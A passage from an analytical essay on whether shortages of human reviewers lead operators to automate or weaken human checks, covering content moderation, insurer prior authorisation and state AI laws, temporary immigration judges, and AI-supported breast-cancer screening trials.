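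The supply of reviewers can also disappear quickly. Sama gave up content moderation in 2023, and Meta later faced lawsuits over conditions at another contractor, Majorel, in Ghana. When a contract ends, the platform may lose a whole trained team at once instead of 5 per cent of it a month. If a new team needs two months' training, the platform has to pay for both teams during the handover or manage with fewer trained reviewers. Replacing a contractor that brought in speakers of a dozen languages would take longer. A platform that closes its teams at home, as some have in Europe, also has fewer experienced reviewers who could take over.

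Reviewers in lower-wage countries can almost fully replace domestic reviewers for simple posts in widely spoken languages. For a Danish post full of local references, the replacement may have to be a Dane living abroad, who will not necessarily be cheap to hire.

### When software costs less than the office

Falling AI prices can make software cheaper than human review even where wages are very low. A 19-second review costs 6.7 cents at Sama's fee, and only about 1 cent of that is the moderator's pay. If moderators worked for nothing, the review would still cost 5.6 cents. Once software can review a post for less than that, cutting wages cannot make human review cheaper than software.

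Better pay would therefore do little to hasten automation. If Kenyan moderators' wages doubled, a review would cost about 7.7 cents. Software that costs a tenth of a cent would be far cheaper at either wage. Brookings notes that companies have continued to develop automated moderation while workers organise and sue, but the lawsuits are not necessarily the reason.

The remaining argument for a human reviewer is accuracy. Replacing the software's judgment with a person's is worthwhile if

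(software's error rate − reviewer's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of review − cost of software.

If an error costs the platform $2 and the software costs 3 cents a post, a reviewer is worth hiring instead only if her error rate is at least 1.8 percentage points lower than the software's. If the software's price falls to 0.3 cents, the required difference rises to 3.2 points, and if the software is free, to 3.3. After the first large fall in price, further falls make almost no difference, and the decision depends on how often the software is wrong and how much the platform loses when it is. An Indian moderator who deletes whatever the software highlights has the same error rate as the software, so she is not worth hiring even at a very low wage. She might be if she had two minutes per post and permission to disagree with the software.

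## Physicians and lawyers whose review the law requires

When an American health insurer refuses treatment on medical grounds, the law usually requires a physician or another licensed clinician to make the decision. The insurer therefore can't replace these clinicians with software, however cheap the software is, as a platform can replace its moderators. If the insurer can't hire enough clinicians, the number it has can limit how many refusals it issues.

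### How a licensing rule limits supply

Suppose an insurer has 60 doctors who review requests for treatment. Twelve are licensed in the patient's state, and two of those twelve are spine specialists. If the law requires only a physician, any of the 60 can decide a request for spinal surgery. If it requires a physician licensed in the patient's state, only twelve can, and if it also requires a spine specialist, only two can. Spinal requests could then pile up while the other 58 doctors have time to spare.

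Without such a rule, the insurer could teach nurses or analysts to apply its guidelines, much as a platform trains moderators. Under the rule, it has to find a third specialist, perhaps by outbidding a competitor, or pay for some of its existing specialists to get a second licence. Either takes weeks or months, but federal rules now give many insurers 72 hours to answer an urgent request and seven calendar days to answer a standard one, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*. Within seven days, an insurer can do little except buy overtime from the doctors it has. So even if higher pay would end the shortage within a year, the insurer can still have too few reviewers for the requests due this week.

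### From request to refusal

The WISeR trial in Medicare shows the steps of prior authorisation in more detail than most private insurers publish. A doctor who wants to give a patient one of 13 listed treatments, such as a steroid injection into the spine, sends the patient's records to the private contractor for the state. The contractor checks that the request is complete and that the trial covers the treatment. Software then helps compare the records with Medicare's existing criteria. If the request meets them, the contractor issues a provisional approval valid for 120 days.

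The doctor also needs a tracking number from the company that processes Medicare claims in the region. *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, a page by Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, puts the wait for this number at 48 to 72 hours, on top of the three days for the decision. The doctor can therefore wait nearly a week even when the contractor meets its own deadline.

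If the request does not seem to meet the criteria, a clinician must read it before the contractor can refuse it. The contractor must explain the refusal in detail, and the doctor can resubmit the request with better evidence as many times as necessary. The doctor can also ask for a "peer-to-peer" call with a reviewer who has expertise in the patient's condition. Or the doctor can treat the patient anyway, submit a claim that Medicare will refuse, and appeal the refusal.

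Doctors may skip prior authorisation. If they do, the contractor reviews the claim after treatment but before Medicare pays, and the doctor has 45 days to supply the records.

Many of these routes return the request to a clinician. If the contractor refuses a request, discusses it by telephone and refuses it again, it has used a clinician's time at least twice. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that contractors bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions and receive only one payment per patient, which gives them some reason to get the first decision right.

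The need for permission also burdens patients. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours each way for his spinal injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed permission for them, and he had to come back about a month later. His clinic asked him to make a third visit to fill in a form about how he felt, but he did not go.

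### Who may refuse, state by state

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Congress has not passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare, but the states have passed a good deal. *California SB 1120* (California Legislature, 2024) is one of the earliest and strictest of these laws. It covers reviews before, during and after treatment. Its main rule, quoted in the trade magazine Physicians Practice (2024), is that only a licensed physician, or a licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may refuse or modify a request on grounds of medical necessity.

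California law already contained that rule in nearly the same words, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. SB 1120 mainly added rules for software. A program may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A program that an insurer uses in its reviews must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, treat patients fairly and be open to inspection by the regulator. The clinician who decides must also consider the patient's history and what the treating doctor recommended.

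A doctor who signs fifty refusals in ten seconds has not considered any patient's medical history, so the California law forbids this kind of nominal review as well as refusal by software alone. But it sets no minimum time for a review, and a regulator would need the insurer's own timing records to prove that nobody had opened the file. A wilful violation by a health plan would be a crime, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The law also has a large gap, because many American employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and state insurance laws generally do not apply to those plans.

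RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed such laws in 2026. The laws in Washington, Iowa and Alabama are already in force. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect a year later. Six other states, including California, had acted earlier.

None of these laws lets software make the final decision to refuse, but they differ on who may make it. The Arizona House of Representatives describes a rule that a medical director with an active Arizona licence must make any medical refusal in writing, so a doctor licensed only in Ohio could not do it. In Iowa, software may do the first review, but a refusal needs a qualified reviewer or a "clinical peer", depending on who made the request. The National Law Review adds that Iowa sets specialty and experience requirements for those who handle consultations and appeals. Rules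 like these left the invented insurer with either twelve reviewers or two.

Other states regulate the software more than the reviewer. According to the American Medical Association, Nebraska does not allow an algorithm to be the sole basis for a refusal. An insurer might claim to comply by having a clinician glance at the algorithm's answer and agree. It would be much harder to comply this way in Texas, which bars automated systems from making a refusal "wholly or partly".

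### Approvals without a doctor

These laws restrict refusals but leave insurers free to automate approvals, which the federal government encourages. In June 2025 large insurers publicly pledged to reform prior authorisation. CMS lists the pledge's goals as including immediate approval of most requests by 2027 and review of every clinical denial by a medical professional. CMS's own WISeR model has the same design, with "auto-approvals" wherever possible. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, calls it ironic that CMS announced this new layer of prior authorisation within days of celebrating a pledge to reduce it.

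If R requests arrive each week, software approves a share a of them, and a doctor spends t hours on each of the others, then

physician hours needed = R × (1 − a) × t.

The insurer in the earlier elasticity example needed 750 hours of doctors' time a week and had 500. At 15 minutes per review, 750 hours covers 3,000 reviews. If software approves the 1,000 clearest requests, its doctors can review the remaining 2,000 in the 500 hours. The insurer then doesn't have to raise their pay from $150 an hour to $337.50, which saves it $178,125 a week.

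In exchange, the insurer pays for any of those 1,000 treatments that a doctor would have refused. If a doctor would have refused one in fifty, and each treatment costs $3,500, like the catheter examination that John Cupp's doctor requested, the mistakes cost $70,000 a week. Automatic approval is still much cheaper than hiring doctors. The insurer has removed the human check from a third of its cases, partly because doctors are scarce, but few patients will complain.

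The effect could be large. In its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), CMS cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could automate 50 to 75 per cent of the manual work of prior authorisation. Humata Health, the contractor for Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88 per cent of cases where the records support approval.

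The 88 per cent is the company's own figure, and it covers only requests that qualify for approval. Suppose 700 of 1,000 requests qualify. The software would approve 616 of them at once, and clinicians would receive the other 84 along with the 300 that should be refused. They should therefore approve more than a fifth of the cases they receive. If they instead signed a refusal for every request the software had not approved, they would wrongly refuse all 84.

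### When refusals outnumber the hours

Automatic approval can't handle requests that deserve refusal, so insurers need at least enough doctors to review those. If the hypothetical insurer still has 500 hours of doctors' time a week but now sends them 2,600 requests, the backlog grows by 600 a week. After four weeks, it exceeds a week's work. The law forbids the cheapest response, which is to let the software refuse the extra requests. But it allows the insurer to hire more doctors at the rising prices already described, cut each review from 15 minutes to eleven and a half, or approve the extra 600 without a doctor's review.

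The insurer's choice will depend on how it makes money. An insurer that pays claims from its own funds loses money on every needless approval. A WISeR contractor doesn't pay for the treatments but earns a share of what Medicare saves through refusals, so it earns nothing from an approval. Because a clinician must review a case before the contractor can earn anything from refusing it, the contractor has reason both to hire more clinicians and to hurry their reviews.

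CMS tries to discourage hasty refusals by auditing decisions and cutting the pay of contractors with low quality scores. The digital-rights group EFF sued CMS for the trial's records and found that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. Losing an appeal costs a contractor more, because it forfeits the whole payment for that case.

Those records show delays and, in one state, a plan to approve every request. One request went unanswered for 83 days. About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the system was ready. It said this was "the only path available" because CMS would not postpone the start. Innovaccer earns money only from refusals, so it was prepared to forgo that income for a while. As far as the records show, it lacked working software, not clinicians. Despite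 the plan, doctors in Ohio reported waits of weeks in March, and one described patients in tears over delayed spinal procedures.

Elsewhere, two of the contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Reviewing 20,000 refusals over thirteen weeks would take fewer than three full-time clinicians at four minutes each, about ten at 15 minutes and about nineteen at half an hour. These estimates leave out telephone calls, resubmissions and the requests that clinicians read and approved. Even if those tripled the work, two technology companies could probably have found enough clinicians, at least with more than the six months that CMS gave everyone to prepare. A national shortage of clinicians therefore seems unlikely to explain the delays, though a shortage in one specialty is harder to rule out.

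It is also unclear how carefully the clinicians read the records. An Arizona doctor told KFF Health News that one refusal discussed the patient's mid-back, though the request was for a neck injection. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the contractor refused the request because of numbness. Webb and others suspect that AI invented these details. Humata's chief executive had not heard of any such errors, and tired people also misread records. But a clinician with a few minutes to read either file should have caught the mistake. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and "denial patterns that raise questions".

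CMS could settle part of this by publishing data. In June 2026 a group of Democrats in Congress asked it how many peer-to-peer calls involved a physician in the same specialty as the treating doctor, and how many involved a reviewer who was not a physician. They wrote that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the trial, and that doctors had told them of waiting up to 90 minutes on the phone to arrange a call that took place a week or more later (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Virtix says that a physician is involved in every refusal, but CMS's rules require only an appropriately licensed clinician, so other contractors may be using nurses. Without data on who does the reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the right specialists are scarce or the contractors have hired too few.

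Some of the clinical work has shifted to the hospitals seeking approval. Hospitals in Washington state told their trade association that they had added staff to handle the paperwork, and that approvals were taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. A hospital executive quoted by the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell said that clinicians were "sacrificing time with patients" to argue with the system. The health system as a whole may not save physician hours even if the contractors do.

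WISeR may end before it can be fully evaluated. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in a decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) that the notice creating WISeR was a formal rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal the notice. Hanson reports that a House bill to bar federal money for the trial stalled, and that the stopgap spending law Congress passed instead let the trial continue. That law expires on 11 December, and opponents could use the next spending bill to halt the trial.

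### How Cigna met the rule without the hours

Doctors using Cigna's PXDX system spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, which shows how an insurer can produce the required signatures with almost no doctors. ProPublica obtained the monthly scorecards Cigna sent its medical directors. In the first two months of 2022, one doctor refused 121,000 claims, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. Those three signed some 264,000 of the roughly 300,000 refusals. At four minutes a claim, the first doctor's refusals would have been two months' work for about two dozen doctors.

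Cigna also pressed its doctors for speed on cases that they did open. According to another ProPublica article, which the doctors' campaign group PNHP republished, Cigna's dashboards for early 2022 set medical directors a target of four minutes for a prior authorisation and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Colleagues told one medical director, a doctor named Day, that they couldn't decide such cases in four minutes and do a good job.

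Reviewing small claims in full could have cost Cigna more than refusing them saved. In 2014, the company added a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. Until then it had paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. A company presentation had estimated that using PXDX for the test would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Even at $150 each, well below the few hundred dollars that a proper refusal could cost, full reviews of those claims would have cost $2.7 million.

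If Cigna had had to review each refusal properly, it would have done better to keep paying the claims. The physician-review rule protects patients with small claims mainly by making refusals too expensive, which can work even if a doctor never reads the file. Nominal review removes that protection because a signature that takes a second costs almost nothing.

A former executive who helped conceive the system said that Cigna's lawyers had approved it, but thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone". The Maryland Insurance Administration said that medical directors would have difficulty complying with state law if they were only rubber-stamping the software's output. Dave Jones, a former insurance commissioner of California, thought the practice deserved an investigation.

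Cigna disputed the reporting and said that PXDX reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. The reviews cannot block care already given, but a patient who has to pay $350 for a blood test may skip the next one. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, doubted that the system existed to speed up payment, since Cigna had been paying these claims before.

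In 2023 two members of Cigna plans sued the company in federal court in California. They argued, according to The Hospitalist, that PXDX violates a state requirement for a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge ruled only on whether the claims were legally sufficient, not on what Cigna's doctors had done or whether it was illegal.

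### Independent review after a refusal

A patient who loses an appeal to the insurer can often ask for an independent medical review, in which a doctor who doesn't work for the insurer reads the record. Nick van Terheyden, the physician whose vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, needed one after a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. That doctor did so because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. The outside reviewer found that the test had confirmed the deficiency and that van Terheyden was at risk of a fracture without supplements.

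Handling appeals takes less of doctors' time than reviewing every refusal. Cigna expected about 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal. On 300,000 refusals that is 15,000 appeals. If each takes a doctor half an hour, the total is 7,500 hours, compared with 20,000 for a four-minute review of every refusal. An insurer short of doctors, or unwilling to pay for them, could therefore refuse first and rely on appeals to find its mistakes. Howrigon described the financial reasoning in much the same way.

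This approach corrects only the mistakes that somebody reports, and many patients will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than appeal. The DelBene letter cites federal inspectors who found in 2018 that Medicare Advantage plans had overturned 75 per cent of the refusals that were appealed, and a 2026 report that put the figure at 95 per cent for care after a hospital stay. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so most of the refusals that nobody appealed may have been correct. But if even a tenth of the 285,000 unappealed refusals in the Cigna example were wrong, that would be 28,500 mistakes, almost twice the number of appeals.

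WISeR also relies on appeals, which Medicare pays separate contractors to handle. The official in charge told KFF Health News that CMS had accounted for a change in the number of appeals.

### Immigration judges

A government that needs more legally qualified people can change the qualification, which an insurer can't do. The American immigration courts did this in 2025. Immigration judges, not software, decide whether the government may deport someone, including asylum seekers. The judges work for the Justice Department and are not part of the independent judiciary, so the department both hires them and sets most of the requirements for the job.

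At the start of 2025, about 700 immigration judges had more than 3.5 million pending cases, or some 5,000 each, which looks like a clear shortage of reviewers. The Justice Department still dismissed dozens of judges during the year, and others resigned or accepted offers to leave. More than a hundred had gone by the autumn. Congress provided money in July 2025 to hire more, but the same law caps the number of judges at 800 from November 2028.

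In August 2025 the Justice Department also relaxed its rules for temporary immigration judges. A 2014 rule had required them to be former immigration judges, former members of the immigration appeals board, administrative law judges, or department lawyers with at least ten years' experience of immigration law. The new rule lets the department appoint any lawyer for renewable terms of up to six months. Within days it emerged that the Defense Department had approved the transfer of up to 600 military and civilian lawyers to serve in these posts. If all of them had come, there would have been nearly as many of them as permanent judges.

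The department could do this by itself because the statute requires only that an immigration judge be an attorney appointed by the attorney general. The department itself had set every requirement beyond a law licence, much as a platform sets its own training course. An insurer in Arizona does not have this freedom, because the state decides who may refuse a request.

The department argued that experience of immigration law does not always predict who will make a good judge, and that some lawyers from other fields had done the job well. The argument has some merit, since permanent judges did not need such experience either. But permanent judges have time to learn on the job, while a lawyer on a six-month term may leave around the time the training becomes useful. The law is complicated, many people in court have no lawyer to point out a mistake, and a wrong decision can send someone back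 to a country where they are in danger. Researchers could study how much the lost experience matters by comparing how often appeals overturn the decisions of temporary and permanent judges on similar cases.

The backlog was too large for the dismissals to have caused it. In 2018 the department set judges a quota of 700 completed cases a year. At that pace, a hundred more judges would complete 70,000 cases a year, or about 2 per cent of those waiting. Clearing the rest in five years would take about a thousand judges, even if no new cases arrived. But the department caused at least part of the gap that the military lawyers came to fill. If it had simply been short of judges, it would not have dismissed experienced ones while looking for less experienced replacements. It kept a human decision in every case but lowered the standard for the person who makes it, and this change would look like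 an improvement if measured only by the number of judges.

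## Replacing radiologists' readings in breast screening

The immigration courts dealt with their backlog by accepting less experienced judges. Some breast-screening programmes have instead given part of the reading to software, and their leaders have said publicly that there are too few breast radiologists. This is the best-documented case of operators citing a shortage of reviewers as their reason for reducing a human check, because researchers have counted the readings saved, the cancers found and the women called back unnecessarily.

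### Double reading and arbitration

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. Under double reading, two radiologists each decide whether to recall her, which means asking her back for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where the two readers discuss it or other readers decide. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers wanted to recall.

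*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that of every 1,000 women screened in Norway in 2024, about 72 went to arbitration, the programme recalled 32, and about 6 turned out to have cancer. Half of all readings took 25 seconds or less. Radiologists therefore spend most of their reading time confirming that women do not have cancer, which makes the work an obvious candidate for automation.

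The software scores each image by how suspicious it looks, and programmes have tried three ways of using the score:

- *Replacing one reader.* A radiologist and the software each read every image, and people arbitrate if the two disagree.
- *Single reading.* One radiologist reads the images that the software rates as low-risk, and two read the rest.
- *Clearing.* The software declares the low-risk images normal, and radiologists read only the rest.

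Only clearing leaves some women's images without any human review.

### Denmark's Capital Region

Until 18 November 2021, two radiologists read every image in the screening programme for the region around Copenhagen. After that, one senior radiologist read the low-risk images, about two-thirds of the total, and two still read the others, with software marking suspicious areas. Buying and installing the system took three months, according to *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, slides by the head of the programme, Vejborg (2026), whereas training a radiologist takes more than five years.

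*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues) compared 60,751 women screened in the 13 months before AI was introduced with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after. The number of readings fell by 33.5 per cent. Radiologists found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 7.0, and the share of screened women who were recalled but did not have cancer fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent.

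A before-and-after comparison is good evidence about the number of readings, which follows almost directly from the new rule. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because other things changed too. The median time since the last screening was 993 days in the later group and 845 days in the earlier one, so the later group's tumours had more time to grow. Vejborg's slides compare women who had waited about equally long. Detection was still higher with the software in each of three groups, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

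The fall in recalls may be partly a return to normal. The region recalled 3.09 per cent of women just before the change and 2.46 per cent after it, but the rate had been 2.5 per cent in the previous screening round.

The slides also show that by the end of 2022, single radiologists had read 53,438 low-risk images, recalled 215 of the women and found 14 cancers. In all 14 cases they saw something that was new or had changed since the woman's last mammogram. The software couldn't make that comparison because it didn't use earlier images. At a minute per reading, the work took about 890 hours, or 64 hours for each cancer. A region short of radiologists might find more cancers by giving those hours to women with symptoms, though it would miss the 14.

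### The Swedish randomised trial

Sweden's MASAI trial tested much the same design as Denmark's and provides stronger evidence on accuracy. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Because the assignment was random, a longer wait or a change in the population can't explain the results.

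The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. The trial tested whether screening with AI was non-inferior, meaning that the data had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher than without AI, a margin set in advance. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The method passed because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the result as a 12 per cent reduction, but the interval is also consistent with a modest increase.

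Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening, compared with 262 in the other group, but the AI group had only slightly fewer interval cancers (82, compared with 93). Some of the extra cancers that this difference doesn't explain would probably have appeared later, and some might have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. Later screening rounds should help to tell these apart. The false positive rates were almost equal, at 1.5 per cent with AI and 1.4 per cent in the other group.

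Interim results had shown 44 per cent fewer readings. Gommers told ecancer that the trial did not support replacing radiologists, because at least one still read every image. The researchers also warned that their radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so less experienced ones might do worse. Denmark likewise gave its single readings to 19 senior specialists. The design therefore needs fewer readings, but it may make a short-staffed programme more dependent on experienced radiologists, who are the hardest to replace.

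### New South Wales

In New South Wales, Australia, software has replaced one of the two readers of some women's mammograms. The first stage, announced in 2024, covered selected women aged 50 to 59 (NSW Health, *BreastScreen NSW introduces machine reading technology in an Australian first*, 2024). In January 2026, Rough reported in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage* that the programme would extend the software's use to everyone having a first screening mammogram.

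BreastScreen NSW's *New machine reading technology* (2024) gives a growing population and "a widely reported shortage of radiologists" as the reasons for using the software. One radiologist still reads each image, but the software has taken over the initial reading that another radiologist used to do. The page's statement that the software supports specialists and does not replace them is therefore true only of the radiologist who still reads each image. Women cannot opt out of having the software read their images.

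The results so far are encouraging but hard to interpret. According to the NSW Government's *BreastScreen NSW expands machine reading to all women*, the software had read more than 19,000 images and detected more than 130 cancers, and the government expected 20 per cent fewer recalls. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of those cancers a second radiologist would have found, or whether they would have found others. However, the state says a study it ran before the rollout produced results comparable to ordinary reading.

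Starting with first-time screening makes sense because the women have no earlier mammogram, so a radiologist can't make the comparison that revealed the 14 Danish cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's software on NHS images, the software also did particularly well on first screens, though New South Wales uses a different product.

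South Australia is being more cautious. BreastScreen SA (2026) announced a trial in July that randomly assigns women to one of two groups and lets them opt out. It should provide clearer evidence than the New South Wales figures.

### Spain's test of clearing images without a reader

The Spanish trial AITIC tested a strategy in which software cleared low-risk images without a radiologist. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied this strategy and the standard one to the same 31,301 women in Córdoba. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every image without AI. Under the AI strategy, the software declared the images of 19,917 women normal, and two radiologists with AI support read those of the other 11,384. The women whose images the software cleared still had the standard double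 reading, so none of them relied on software alone.

The AI strategy needed 63.6 per cent fewer readings and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it also raised recalls by 14.8 per cent, from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent of women. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 5 per cent. The confidence interval for the increase in recalls ran from 9.0 to 20.6 per cent, entirely above that margin, so the strategy failed the test.

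Testing both strategies on every woman gives a precise comparison of what each finds, because there are no differences between groups. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that the standard strategy missed, and missed 24 that the standard strategy found. The software had cleared 11 of those 24. Two radiologists had read the images of the other 13 with the software's help, so removing the readers did not cause most of the misses.

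The same design can't measure interval cancers separately for each strategy, because each woman had the benefit of both. It also can't show what happens to a programme after software has cleared most images for years without a radiologist reading them. Radiologists would see a higher share of suspicious images, and nobody would notice by chance if the software started making a new kind of mistake.

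Results also differed by type of scan. On ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 1.3 per cent more of them. On tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast, detection and recalls hardly changed. But nine of the 11 cancers that the software wrongly cleared were in tomosynthesis images, so tomosynthesis was not clearly the safer scan to leave unread by radiologists.

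### How arbitration and recalls use up the time saved

The number of readings is an incomplete measure of workload. If the software flags an image that a radiologist considers normal, somebody has to arbitrate. If the programme recalls the woman, a specialist may have to examine her, perform an ultrasound and perhaps take a biopsy. The people who do this are often the same breast radiologists whose time the software was meant to save.

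A rough formula for the time saved is

net minutes saved = readings saved × 1 − extra arbitrations × 5 − extra recalls × 60.

Hovda and colleagues estimated that in Norway a reading takes a minute and a recall takes an hour. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) assumed that an arbitration takes as much staff time as five readings, which at a minute each is five minutes. Replacing one of two readers saves 1,000 minutes per 1,000 women. Either 200 extra arbitrations or 17 extra recalls would cancel that saving.

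Warren and colleagues tested this design on old images from two London centres and had 22 readers arbitrate the disputed cases afresh. When software replaced the second reader, arbitrations rose by 142 per cent at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22 per cent at the centre that already arbitrated every proposed recall. The table shows the formula applied to both centres, the Spanish trial and a pessimistic scenario from Norway in which recalls rise from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent.

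| Case, per 1,000 women | Reading time saved | Extra arbitration | Extra recall work | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London centre arbitrating disagreements (Warren and colleagues) | 1,000 min | 275 min | −360 min | 1,085 min |
| London centre arbitrating all recalls (Warren and colleagues) | 1,000 min | 125 min | None | 875 min |
| Spanish trial (Elías-Cabot and colleagues) | 1,270 min | Not counted | 425 min | 845 min |
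| Norwegian scenario (Hovda and colleagues) | 1,000 min | None | 1,380 min | −380 min |

At the first London centre, arbitration saved more work than it added, because the arbiters rejected so many false alarms that recalls fell. In the Spanish trial, extra recalls used up about a third of the time saved. Some of that work was worth doing, since the roughly 220 extra recalls led to the detection of 30 more cancers. But it still took specialists' time, and a programme that counted only readings would overestimate how many radiologists it could spare.

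Warren and colleagues put the net time saving at the two London centres at 40 per cent, without counting recalls. They divided the time saved by the time for the initial readings alone. As a share of the time for all reading and arbitration, the saving is about 34 per cent. The software also couldn't process about 9 per cent of the women's images, which would still need two human readers.

The reduction in readings also depends on how many people take part in each arbitration. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) modelled 17 ways of using AI with data from 10,889 women in Scotland. Their main version, which included an extra human check of images that only the software had found suspicious, would reduce readings by 31 per cent with one arbiter, 25 per cent with two and 19 per cent with three. The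 extra check found 11 cancers that double reading had missed.

Arbiters can also overrule the software when it is right. In the London study, they overruled it on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. For 84 of these women, the researchers could compare the software's marks with the location of the cancer. In 36, the software had not marked the right place, so the arbiters had some reason for doubt. In 24, it had marked only the cancer. Many of these cancers appeared only years later and may have been barely visible at the time.

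Software can increase or reduce arbitration, depending on how it is used. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation with 249,402 mammograms, found more arbitration when software replaced either reader, but less when it handled the lowest- and highest-risk cases and left the rest to radiologists.

Removing every human reading would save much less time than it seems. Vejborg's slides describe a simulation on 114,421 women in which software did all the reading and found as many cancers as radiologists, but false positives rose from 2,107 to 5,825. Vejborg counts one recall examination as 30 to 50 readings, so the extra recalls would have used up between half and four-fifths of the reading time saved. This estimate leaves out any time saved on arbitration.

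Operators can also change how much work AI saves by moving a threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 26 studies, describes the reduction in workload as a setting the operator chooses rather than a property of the technology. Denmark raised its limit for single reading in May 2022, so more images were read by only one radiologist. A badly chosen threshold can lead to too many recalls. In one British programme in the review, the manufacturer's setting would have recalled 48.3 per cent of women. Local adjustment reduced this to 13.0 per cent, but the rate roughly tripled after an upgrade to the X-ray equipment's software, and the programme needed a new threshold.

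### Reading as a share of the job

Even a large cut in readings frees only a small part of a breast radiologist's week. Hovda and colleagues surveyed all 16 Norwegian breast centres and found a total of 70.7 radiologist posts. Reading screening images took up the equivalent of 6.5 posts, or 9 per cent. Replacing one of the two readers with software at every centre would save about 3.3 posts' worth of work. The rest of the radiologists' time goes on arbitration, recalls, patients with symptoms and other tasks that reading software does not do.

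The estimate is probably generous, since it allows a full minute for each reading and leaves out the time specialists would spend testing and monitoring the software. Norway's figures may not apply to a programme where radiologists do little except screening, but they suggest that the software can relieve a shortage of screen readers without doing much about a shortage of breast radiologists.

British hospitals report even less relief. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, only one in five radiology departments said that AI had reduced its workload. Of the measures they had tried to raise productivity, heads of department were least likely to say that AI had helped. Among those who had introduced it, 28 per cent saw an improvement and 61 per cent saw no effect. One radiologist said that AI "slows down my acute stroke reporting as I have to check the AI".

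The census is consistent with the trials because it covers all of radiology and many kinds of software. The Danish programme saved time because its rules let a radiologist skip a reading. When a radiologist must still report a scan, software that marks it removes no reading and adds something to check. A hospital can therefore buy accurate software and save no time unless it also changes who must read the scans.

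Britain is still testing whether to change those rules for breast screening. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported on a major new trial, EDITH, in late November. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The Norwegian figures support this warning, though the College has an interest in making it.

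### Whether scarcity was the reason

The Danish programme has been consistent about its motive. In the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*, Vejborg says that the region, the country and the world are short of breast radiologists, and that the goal was to reduce workload without lowering quality. The later slides also give reducing workload as the main goal.

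The screening intervals offer some independent support. Denmark offers women aged 50 to 69 a mammogram every two years, or 730 days. In the year before the software arrived, the median interval was 845 days, so the programme was running about four months late. It clearly lacked some kind of capacity, but the pandemic may have caused much of the delay, and the shortage may have been in the clinics where radiographers take the images rather than among the people who read them.

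Neither the slides nor the published results include the number of vacant posts, the pay the region offered or how long it had tried to hire, so it is unclear whether higher pay would have filled the posts. If the whole country was short of radiologists, the region could have recruited only from other Danish hospitals or from abroad, whereas software was available within three months.

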